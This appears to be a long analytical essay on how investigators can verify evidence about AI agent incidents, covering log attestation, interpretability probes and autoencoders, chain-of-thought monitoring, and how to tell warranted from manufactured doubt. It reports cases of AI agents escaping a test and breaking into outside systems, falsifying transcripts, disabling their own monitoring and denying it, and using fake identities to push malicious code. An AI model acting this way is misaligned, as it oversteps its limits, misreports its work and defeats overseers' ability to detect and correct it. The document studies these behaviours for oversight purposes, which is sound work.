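Signatures from three organisations are worth less if each assumes that another has checked the log. If five people check independently and each has a one in ten chance of missing an error, all five should miss it only once in 100,000 times. Yet Anderson describes how a US Air Force plane flew from North Dakota to Louisiana in 2007 with six nuclear warheads that nobody knew were on board. Handlers, ground crew, a driver, a control centre and the navigator had all skipped or botched their checks. A regulator that signs every fingerprint automatically can show when a log existed, but hasn't confirmed that the log is true. To test auditors who are supposed to examine the contents, overseers could occasionally send them records with planted contradictions.

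The treaty designers had their readings signed inside the borehole, before the host could alter them. With AI, three honest parties might sign a log that a doctored harness had already falsified, as in the experiment by Dai and colleagues. Hardware attestation moves the check closer to where the log is produced. A processor hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. The investigator can compare this hash with the hash of a harness that outsiders have inspected. If they match, and the chip is sound, she knows which program was running at 2:14. She still doesn't know whether the program had a bug, or whether an engineer gave it the command through a channel it was built to accept.

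With attestation, the chip's manufacturer could also forge evidence, as could anyone who extracts the chip's key. In 2025 academic researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract attestation keys from Intel server processors with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack requires physical access, which an AI company has to every server in its own data centre. Like the treaty's host, the company holds the equipment meant to check it, but here no concrete protects that equipment. Someone else could run the servers, or an inspector could seal them, but the company would then have to trust that person with its model's weights.

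Treaty partners settle such questions by negotiation. In the arrangement described in slides from Los Alamos, another US weapons laboratory, the host certifies monitoring equipment, the monitor authenticates it, and either side has a veto. A country may accept intrusive equipment because it wants its rival to accept the same. An AI company usually gets no such concession from its customers, so it has less reason to agree to joint custody unless a contract, an insurer or the law requires it.

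## What a reading of a model's internals can prove

An interpretability output is a conclusion drawn from a model's internals, whereas a log entry records that something happened. While a model processes text, it computes activations, long lists of numbers that change with every token (a word or part of a word). Interpretability tools turn these numbers into statements about what the model represents, and those statements can be wrong even if every number is genuine.

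Suppose the model provider runs the agent's conversation with the investigator back through the model and reports that a pattern labelled "concealment" was active when the agent wrote that it never sent the deletion command. The company's lawyers can accept that the provider's file is authentic and unaltered but still deny that the pattern has anything to do with concealment. Getting from the record to the event now requires inferring the activations from the file and then their meaning from the activations, and a signature protects only the first inference.

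*Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) reports a similar gap in a program that manages simulated investments and contains no language model. The program's records traced its solutions to a logged calculation, but its internal check didn't measure the risk figure that a reader would assume it certified.

### Probes, autoencoders and translators

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to tell apart two kinds of passage, such as honest and deceptive statements. They then apply it to new activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes the two kinds, but the model may not use that information.

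A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into features without needing examples that someone has sorted beforehand. If x is a list of activations and each d is a direction that the autoencoder has learned, then:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

A feature is active when its z value is not zero, and most z values are zero. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The autoencoders represented each list of 2,304 activations as a combination of 80 to 320 of 73,728 features, depending on the setting. To name a feature, researchers usually collect the passages in which it is most active and ask a person or a language model what the passages have in common. The label "concealment" would therefore be a guess based on examples.

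Other tools translate activations into text. Anthropic has trained "activation oracles", language models that answer questions about activations. Its Jacobian lens lists words for the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens that filters out spurious words. These outputs are the easiest to read, but a reader can't tell from a fluent answer which activations it came from.

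### Answering a charge of forgery

If the company says that the provider made up the reading, the provider can let other people repeat the computation that produced it. Most logs can't be checked this way because they record events that can't be repeated, such as the deletion. The provider commits to the model's weights, the transcript, the trained interpretability tool and the analysis code by publishing a hash of each. Anyone with access to the files can then run the analysis and compare results.

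The provider should commit to the tool and the code before the dispute begins. Otherwise it could try many analyses and report the one that suited it. If 160 features are active at each token, a 50-token reply has 8,000 activations that the provider could search for something suspicious.

Rerunning the model on the transcript shows what the model computes from it, but not whether the conversation took place, so the transcript still needs its own protection.

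A language model's replies vary, so an analyst repeating a run should feed in the agent's original reply instead of generating a new one. Small differences may remain because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. If a tool flags any score above 5, scores of 5.01 and 4.99 from two runs would look like a contradiction. The parties can prevent this by comparing scores instead of flags and agreeing beforehand how close two scores must be. If a tool answers in prose, they can run it many times and report how often each answer appears.

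Retraining the tool can cause larger differences, because the features an autoencoder finds depend on its random starting values. The provider therefore has to keep the trained tool, not just the instructions for training it.

Secret weights are a bigger obstacle, because outsiders can't check the published hash without them. The provider could let a regulator rerun the analysis on its premises, but customers would then have to trust the regulator. Cryptography may offer another way. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. The proofs are a kind of zkSNARK, which can show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs. An interpretability analysis is also a computation, so a similar proof could in principle cover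 one.

The proof multiplies the cost of running the model by 70 to 95, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). That is too expensive for every message but might be affordable for the few minutes in dispute.

Interpretability doesn't help if nobody can run the model any more. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes METR as saying that it could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, and METR's 91-page report doesn't contain the word "interpretability".

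### Patterns in networks that have learned nothing

The lawyers also object that the method would find "concealment" in anything. Rerunning the analysis doesn't address this objection, because a bad method gives the same bad result every time.

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested so many places that some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model, after replacing its weights with random numbers. When the model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, several patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was favourable, at the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. A probe also predicted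 this better than chance.

About 5 in every 100 meaningless patterns will pass a 5 percent test, but a standard correction for the number of tests should remove these correlations. The probe's result is harder to dismiss as chance, because a random network can still carry information about the words it receives. A probe might detect the difference between "awful" and "wonderful" even though the network has never learned what either word means.

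Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on a larger scale in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model label each one. The language model used the label to judge whether marks in a passage correctly showed where the feature was active. Labels that led to accurate judgments got high scores.

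Labels for the random copies scored about as well as labels for the trained original in the largest model, but worse in the smallest. Heap and colleagues also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word. The resulting labels scored close to chance, so the scoring method doesn't give every label a high score.

The labels from the random networks may well have been correct. Features in those networks tended to respond to one word or a few, and "active on the word *delete*" can be an accurate label even in a network that has learned nothing. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract content, but the score didn't capture that difference. A high score for the "concealment" label would therefore show that the label can be used to predict when the feature is active, but not that the feature has anything to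 do with the agent's intentions.

### Features planted in advance

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether four autoencoder designs could recover known features from artificial activations, each made by combining about 20 of 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent.

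The autoencoders found almost exclusively the most common features. This is a problem for oversight because the features an investigator is looking for may be rare. For example, a customer-service agent might conceal something once in a hundred thousand conversations. If the company reports that an autoencoder found no sign of concealment, the investigator should give that report little weight.

Recovery also depended heavily on the autoencoder's design. When all the planted features were equally common, the best design recovered 99.9 percent of them, while another recovered 3 out of 3,200. Artificial data may differ from a real model's activations, so neither figure measures how many of a real model's features an autoencoder would find.

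Korznikov and colleagues used real models to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they kept some part at or near random values. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of the labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding features that track a known concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact in the model without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

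The partly random versions still learned something. In one, each direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point. The comparison shows that these four tests are poor at telling a good autoencoder from a bad one, but it doesn't show that trained autoencoders find nothing real.

### Features that look alike

A feature can have a plausible label and still have no influence on a particular answer. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model the colour of grass and found two features that were active on the word "green". Both had similar activating examples and promoted similar words, but suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other did not change it. The second feature seemed to concern programmers' colour codes. When the researchers suppressed it and asked for the code for green, the model gave the code for blue.

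Goel and colleagues found the same thing in a case closer to the investigator's. Claude Haiku 4.5 played an assistant that could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. Several features looked related to desperation, but only one of them made the model commit blackmail when strengthened. Goel and colleagues think that one of the others represented talk about being willing to act rather than acting. The lawyers could say the same about "concealment", because the investigator had just asked the agent about a disputed log, which made concealment a topic of the conversation whether or not the agent was lying.

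Labels are a weak guide to which features affect a model's answer. Goel and colleagues assembled ten groups of three to five similar features, with only one feature in each group that changed the answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank them. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given the usual examples. Adding the words each feature promotes and information about which later features it affects improved the score to 0.355. The test was small, and the researchers deliberately chose features that were hard to tell apart.

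*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes other misleading interpretability results. Maps that show which parts of an input influenced a model's output can look sensible even after researchers randomise the model's weights. Researchers have also built inputs that change such a map arbitrarily while the output stays the same. An outsider who can send text to an agent might be able to do something similar with other tools, producing a few absurd readings and then citing them as a reason to ignore the genuine ones.

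### How to validate a method

The provider can start by running the same analysis on a network that it knows contains nothing relevant. If the "concealment" score is no higher in the real model than in 20 randomised copies, it is not evidence of concealment. If the score is higher than in all 20, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5 percent. Another control, which takes less compute, is to shuffle the honesty labels on a probe's training passages and retrain it. If the probe did as well after the shuffle, it would not be detecting honesty.

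*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls comparison with a random network a low bar. A feature that merely responds to talk about concealment would pass, because a random network does not represent that concept. The provider also needs controls that resemble the disputed case, such as conversations in which an honest agent correctly denies a similar accusation.

Some measurements distinguish trained networks from random ones. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks at how features at one stage of a computation affect features at the next. In every comparison, each feature depended on fewer earlier features in trained networks than in networks with randomised weights. This is evidence that the method can detect learned computation, but it doesn't show that the label on any particular feature is correct.

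Causal interventions, like the ones on the "green" features, provide more useful evidence. If suppressing the "concealment" feature makes the model admit to the deletion, the feature affects what the model says about it. The admission could still be false, since altering a model's activations may make it say things that aren't true.

Interventions can also mislead. A model may compute the same thing in two places, so suppressing one has no effect even though it was involved. An intervention can also push the computation through a route that the model doesn't normally use. In the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, partly random autoencoders did as well as trained ones at changing single facts. Researchers studying small models have found many incompatible explanations that fit the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that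 fit instead of choosing one.

The most useful test for a dispute would use whole models with planted traits. Researchers could train some models to hide their actions and others to report them honestly, then give the tool to analysts who don't know which is which. This would measure the two error rates needed to apply Bayes' rule. Suppose the investigator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the agent's denial is false. If the tool flags 90 percent of false denials and 5 percent of true ones, a flag raises her estimate to 95 percent. If it instead flags 60 percent of true denials, because it responds to the topic, a flag raises her estimate only to 60 percent.

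The lawyers could reasonably reply that a trait planted by researchers may be easier to detect than one that developed on its own. The error rates would be more convincing if they held up across several ways of planting the trait. But this objection is narrower than the claim that the method finds patterns in anything, and further tests can address it.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A record of this text can be authentic without being faithful, meaning that the reasons in it may not be the ones that produced the action. For example, a tamper-evident log can prove that an agent wrote "I'll remove the unused tables" at 2:13, but not that this was why it deleted the database.

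*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes reading a model's written reasoning as a promising but imperfect way to detect an intention to misbehave, and warns that it may become less useful as developers change how they build models. The OpenAI incident supports calling the method both promising and imperfect. OpenAI said that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. However, METR found that the agents had researched how to falsify or delete their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful small-scale falsifications, and METR could not rule out better ones that it had missed.

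An agent's written reasoning is stronger evidence when it incriminates the agent than when it clears the agent. An agent that wants to escape blame has a reason to write an innocent explanation but little reason to write down a plan to destroy data.

### Where the tools stand in December 2026

Developers want interpretability partly because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain models completely towards safety work that could produce results within about 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary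 line of defence.

Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, moving from reverse-engineering models to solving specific problems and measuring the results (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). The UK AI Security Institute applies the same caution to monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

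The company's lawyers could accurately quote all three. The quotations would be a good reason not to convict the agent on an activation reading alone, but they wouldn't justify switching off the monitors. Suppose 10 of an agent's 100,000 actions are harmful, and a monitor flags 90 percent of harmful actions and 1 percent of harmless ones. Only 9 of its roughly 1,009 flags would be correct, so a flag by itself would prove almost nothing. But reviewers could check those 1,009 actions against other records, instead of all 100,000, and would find nine of the ten harmful ones.

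### Explanations that people trust too much

An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake and believe a reading because it sounds expert. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, gave 205 people 40 questions each, along with an AI system's answer to each question and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on, which was the explanation in about 65 percent of cases.

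| Ratings | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Based on the participant's own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |

When people relied on the explanation, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. That comparison may exaggerate the danger, because participants who spotted an error would probably have said they relied on their own knowledge. But on hard questions overall, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones.

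The experiment used ordinary written explanations, and its participants were not professional evaluators. But an investigator who reads "concealment feature active, score 8.3" is in a similar position to someone facing a hard question, because she has no knowledge to check it against. The most persuasive explanations in the study combined citations or statistics with a neutral tone, which is also how a technical report presents a feature. An operator could exploit this by showing the investigator a precise-looking reading that clears its agent.

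Fan and colleagues suggest that software should check the figures and citations in an explanation and mark each one as verified or unverifiable, but they haven't tested whether this works. The equivalent for an interpretability reading would be to print the tool's error rates next to the label, which requires measuring them first.

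## Telling warranted doubt from manufactured doubt

Teaching evaluators to ignore claims of forgery is the simplest defence against false ones, but it also makes them ignore warranted doubts. An investigator with this training would dismiss the company's lawyers, but also the engineer who remembers a bug in the logging software. In the earlier example with a 10 percent chance of forgery, the agent was innocent in about half of the incidents that left an incriminating entry. If the investigator ignored every objection, she would suspend all of those innocent agents.

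Doubt about a record is warranted to the extent that there is evidence the record is less reliable than it seemed. Doubt is manufactured if someone raises or sustains it to influence a decision and would have expressed just as much whatever the evidence was. The same doubt can be both. A company may question its log only because it wants its agent back at work, and the log may still be unreliable.

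### Forty years of doubt about smoking

In 1950 researchers in Britain and the United States reported that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily. The heads of the big American tobacco companies met a public relations firm in December 1953, and the following month they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. It said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and that the statistics could apply "with equal force" to many other aspects of modern life. It mentioned other possible causes but gave no evidence for any of them. The companies only needed readers to discount the studies.

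Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway tell this history in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). Earlier in 1953, Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, had reviewed the research for his employer and written that clinical data tended to confirm the link between smoking and lung cancer. A 1969 memo at another tobacco company, Brown & Williamson, included the line "Doubt is our product". In 2006 an American federal judge ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public. Most of the evidence of motive came from internal documents that leaks and lawsuits made public, mostly in the 1990s. An investigator deciding this week whether an AI agent goes back to work can't wait for evidence like that.

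A critic's motive can also be a misleading sign of whether a doubt is warranted. Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, attacked the smoking studies in the late 1950s while he was a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers. He suggested that an inherited trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. He also pointed to an oddity in the British study, in which the cancer patients had reported inhaling slightly less often than the other patients. Fisher had a conflict of interest, but these were real questions about the evidence.

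Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered the first of them in *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (1959). Suppose smoking is harmless, but a trait multiplies the risk of cancer by r. If a share s of smokers and a smaller share n of non-smokers have the trait, smokers' risk divided by non-smokers' risk is:

(1 + (r − 1)s) / (1 + (r − 1)n)

However large r is, this ratio can't exceed s/n. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so to explain that difference, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10 percent of non-smokers had it, at least 90 percent of smokers would have to share it, and nobody had found such a trait. Epidemiologists still use versions of this argument to test whether a hidden cause could explain a result. They would have missed out on this test if they had ignored Fisher because of who paid him.

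### How honest people can stay divided

*Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) showed that doubt can persist among honest people after everyone has seen the evidence, even though such doubt may look manufactured. In the paper's model, scientists choose between an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that might work slightly more or less often, for example 60 or 40 percent of the time. Each scientist has a credence, the probability she gives to the new treatment being better. Scientists with credences above 50 percent try the new treatment on their patients and share the results with everyone. The rest keep using the old treatment, which produces no information about the new one.

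The scientists trust results less when they come from someone whose beliefs are far from their own. Let H be the claim that the new treatment is better, and E a colleague's result. Let d be the gap between the two scientists' credences and m a number for how quickly distrust grows with that gap. O'Connor and Weatherall use a rule for uncertain evidence from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which in this case simplifies to:

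new credence = (1 − w) × P(H | E) + w × P(H), where w is m × d or 1, whichever is smaller

Suppose m is 2, and a scientist with a credence of 40 percent reads that the new treatment worked for six of ten patients. Bayes' rule would raise her credence to 60 percent. If the author's credence is 70 percent, the gap between their credences is 0.3 and w is 0.6, so hers rises only to 48 percent. If the author's credence is 95 percent, w reaches 1 and she ignores the result.

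Suppose the new treatment really is better. The scientists who use it see it work, and their credences climb towards 1. A sceptic who stays at 0.4 soon differs from all of them by more than 0.5, so she gives their results no weight. Neither she nor the other sceptics produce results of their own, so nothing can change her mind, even though everyone can see every result. More evidence makes this worse by moving the moderates she used to listen to out of her range. If m is 1 or less, w never reaches 1, so the sceptics always give new results some weight and the group eventually agrees.

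Lasting disagreement is weak evidence of bad faith, because it can arise in this model even though nobody lies or has an interest in the outcome. The model also gives a reason not to discount critics for disagreeing, even as a defense against trust attacks. Suppose one review team at a company trusts an agent and keeps it running, while another suspends its copy and discounts the first team's logs. The second team gets no new logs of its own, so it may never learn that it was wrong. It would do better to judge the first team by how often its past claims held up when someone checked them.

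*How to Beat Science and Influence People*, by O'Connor, Weatherall and Justin Bruner, adds a propagandist to this kind of model. The propagandist can mislead a policymaker without inventing anything, by passing on only the genuine studies that happened to go the wrong way. If a treatment works 60 percent of the time and each study has ten patients, about 17 of every 100 studies will show it working for fewer than half of their patients. An operator could make a log look unreliable in the same way, by listing only the times it was wrong.

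### Criticism from inside the field

AI safety research needs critics who question its evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) questions the evidence that AI systems may be learning to scheme. It compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that research on scheming risks the same mistakes. All twelve critics worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose own work includes testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

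The ape research also contains a good example of warranted doubt. The psychologist Herbert Terrace taught signs to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky and at first believed that Nim was forming sentences. He had wanted this to be true, but he gave up the claim after studying his own videotapes and seeing that the teachers had often signed first and Nim had copied them. Terrace and his colleagues published this in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (1979).

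Two months after *Lessons from a Chimp*, Apollo Research, known for earlier tests of scheming, worked with OpenAI to count covert actions across 26 evaluations. After special training, the rate for OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. The researchers didn't present the experiment as a reply to the paper, but its measured rates and comparison partly met the paper's complaint about anecdotes. However, the researchers also found that models sometimes recognised the tests, which could explain some of the fall.

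AISI's own later work followed some of the same advice. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined a serious incident at the institute. It compared several models, counted behaviour across 100 simulated scenarios and labelled its most striking excerpts as cherry-picked. The researchers also used a human term, "motivated reasoning", for a pattern in a model's output, but they defined it by what they could observe and said that the underlying motivation was hard to analyse.

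### A report that outsiders couldn't check

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. Outside security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that defenders can search for in their own logs. Without them, nobody outside the investigation could confirm the attack. Anthropic held the records, and its own product seemed remarkably capable in the report.

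Anthropic first reported that the attackers made thousands of requests per second, then soon corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. It did not add indicators when it made the correction. However, Anthropic did say in the report that it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, who could compare its account with their own records. It also acknowledged that Claude had sometimes overstated its findings and invented data during the attacks, which would be an unusual admission in an advertisement. A company may have good reasons to withhold indicators, such as protecting victims or an ongoing investigation.

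Some critics also doubted that an AI model could do what Anthropic described. That objection looks much weaker now that OpenAI agents have broken into Hugging Face, in July 2026, without human attackers directing them. But that incident doesn't show that Anthropic's account of the 2025 attack was accurate, so the complaint about missing indicators is as strong as before.

### An agent's false denial

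In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its coding agents had weakened the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour. One agent disabled alerts to the security team. Another removed a program's monitor and then told the user it hadn't, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

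OpenAI owned the models, ran the agents, kept the records and wrote the report. People still had some reason to believe it, because the disclosure was embarrassing and a company gains little by inventing such a story. People at OpenAI could also check the agent's denial without trusting the agent, by looking at whether the program contained its monitor. Outsiders can't be as sure that the report was complete. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. Missing monitoring also leaves later records incomplete, so an honest critic could question anything the program logged afterwards.

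### One incident with several custodians

The July 2026 incident at AISI left records in more places. The institute had asked AI agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, given them internet access, and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated open-source project. It then invented online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The report found no evidence of real-world harm.

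AISI held the transcripts, but it first noticed the incident when its network monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The code hosting service GitHub had its own evidence of the agent's activity there and confirmed that some of that activity broke its rules. The maintainer had seen the submission, and a member of the public had run the code in an isolated environment because it looked suspicious. To fabricate the incident, AISI would have needed help from GitHub and from people it had never met. AISI also admitted that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and it would have had little reason to invent that. AISI and GitHub later sensibly removed what the agent had left online, so anyone who wants to check the story now has to rely on the copies they hold.

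Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, which is consistent with AISI's total of ten because that total includes one GPT-5.6 Sol run. Anthropic has a reason to blame the test and AISI has a reason to blame the model, but both worked from the same transcripts and shared their findings with each other. Their agreement is therefore better evidence for their interpretation of the transcripts than for the transcripts' authenticity. AISI was also sharing transcripts with METR for an independent review.

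The two analyses seem to conflict on whether information about real people could have stopped the attack. Anthropic replayed the run many times with simulated internet access. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays from early points, but in only 13 percent after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. AISI instead edited a summary of the work so far, when the model was about to submit the malicious code. Mythos 5 continued in every sample, even with 16 corrections indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person on the real internet.

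Timing probably explains much of the difference, since a warning worked before the attack but hardly at all once it was under way. In Anthropic's replays from the middle or late part of the attack, Mythos 5 stopped on its own only 2 percent of the time, and 5 percent when the transcript showed it was dealing with real developers.

Anthropic and AISI differ on why newer Claude models did better. Anthropic suggested that improved training might have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI could not rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs, and the newer Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer models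 raised it much more often.

### An agent that doubted real evidence

Mythos 5 was also an evaluator, since it had to judge whether the maintainer was a real person. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it directly, it often answered that the maintainer was part of the exercise, and gave bad reasons. In 90 percent of its answers it cited a project file with instructions for AI coding tools, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12 percent it cited dates in 2026 as a sign of simulation, although it was running in 2026. In about 1 percent it treated agreement between independent sources as a sign of fakery, although such agreement is evidence against fakery. An evaluator who reasoned this way could never confirm a record by finding a second one.

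The researchers listed 15 types of invalid reasoning, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They took this as a sign of motivated reasoning, since that conclusion would let the model carry on with its plan. But some one-sidedness is to be expected because the maintainer was real, so a model needed bad arguments only to reach the wrong conclusion. A fairer test would include cases where the person is simulated and the model would benefit from believing they were real. The comparison between models is stronger evidence, because Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Claude models. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, without new evidence.

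It isn't clear how much this doubt affected the model's actions. Mythos 5 often continued the attack in situations where it said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person. The stated doubt may have been an excuse for a decision it would have made anyway. The researchers also say they relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and answers, which they had no clear way to verify.

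The same doubt can be correct in other cases. In AISI's simulated scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra said in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it was right. Models also sometimes say they are in a simulation when they are doing real work, and OpenAI has reported a rate of 0.76 percent for this in its internal use. In four other incidents that Anthropic examined, Claude had good reason for doubt at the start because evaluators had told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the open internet. No rule based on the wording of a doubt could distinguish all these cases.

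### Has an AI system run a trust attack?

None of these incidents shows an AI system deliberately trying to make an evaluator discount evidence that the system knew was authentic. The OpenAI agent rebutted the evidence by falsely denying that it had removed the monitor, but it didn't claim that the code or logs were forged. The agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified some of their transcripts, which undermines a record's accuracy or integrity rather than people's trust in it.

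Mythos 5 came closer to a trust attack. When people challenged its code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, used a fake supporter to vouch for the code, and described the problem as an "honest mistake". All of this was deception about the code. It would have been a trust attack if the fake supporter had called the outside developer's test results fabricated.

Mythos 5's reasoning could have had the effect of a trust attack without being one. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, a monitor that reviews transcripts would probably not have flagged the model, because its reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A monitor that reads "these people are simulated" may discount real evidence of harm. But nothing shows that Mythos 5 wrote that to influence a monitor, and AISI could not establish when the model understood that its targets were real.

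The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. Investigators can identify an attack only if they later confirm that the disputed record was genuine. If the dispute is never settled, the attack would look like any other unresolved dispute. Developers also hold most of the relevant records.

### Four tests of a doubt

An investigator can't read motives, and the wording of a doubt doesn't settle whether it is warranted. She can observe how the person or system who raised it behaves:

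1. Is the doubt specific? "This server's clock was wrong in June" is specific, and "logs can be faked" isn't.
2. Would named evidence settle it? The objector should say what would end the doubt before anyone looks for it.
3. Does the objector apply it evenly to welcome findings? A company that calls its log unreliable may have used the same log last month to bill customers.
4. Does it survive an answer? The doubt should still have a basis after the best available reply. A bad sign is an objector who repeats it unchanged.

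| Doubt | Specific? | Would named evidence settle it? | Applied evenly? | After an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco companies on the smoking studies | No | They named no result that would | No, a company chemist accepted the link in private | Repeated for decades |
| Fisher on an inherited trait | Yes | Yes, the trait's frequency in smokers and non-smokers | Unclear | Much weaker, but he never withdrew it |
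| *Lessons from a Chimp* on scheming | Yes | Partly, better-controlled experiments | Partly, in the institute's later work | Narrower |
| Missing indicators in the espionage report | Yes | Yes, the indicators | Probably, since such reports often include them | Still stands |
| "AI couldn't have done it" | Partly | Yes, another AI attack | Unclear | Refuted as a general claim |
| OpenAI agent's denial | No, it named no faulty record | Yes, the program's code | Unknown | Unknown |
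| Mythos 5 on whether the maintainer was real | Yes | No reliable stopping point | No | Attack continued after 16 corrections |
| AISI on the newer Claude models | Yes | Yes, a test that models don't recognise | Yes | Still open |

AISI passes the third test because it raised doubts in both directions. It warned that models might misbehave more in tests than in real use if they think their targets are simulated, and less if they recognise an alignment test. The criticisms of interpretability tools also do well on the first two tests, since a comparison with a randomised network could settle some of them.

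The first test is the easiest to pass dishonestly. Mythos 5 gave detailed reasons for its mistaken belief, and the company's lawyers can name six engineers. The lawyers could also pass the second test by citing evidence that costs too much to obtain, such as a full forensic examination of every company server. The other two tests are harder to fake because they depend on what the objector did before the dispute and does after it. If an agent has no history of judging records, though, there is little to compare.

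People with honest doubts may also be unable to give specifics. An engineer may suspect that someone altered the log but lack the access to find out how, or may fear for her job if she gives details. A customer can't name the file that would settle the matter if the company has never said which files exist. The investigator should therefore respond to a vague doubt by asking questions. If the engineer says only that "something is wrong with that server", the investigator can ask her what she saw and when, and then search for the evidence.

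## Who must prove what when a record is challenged

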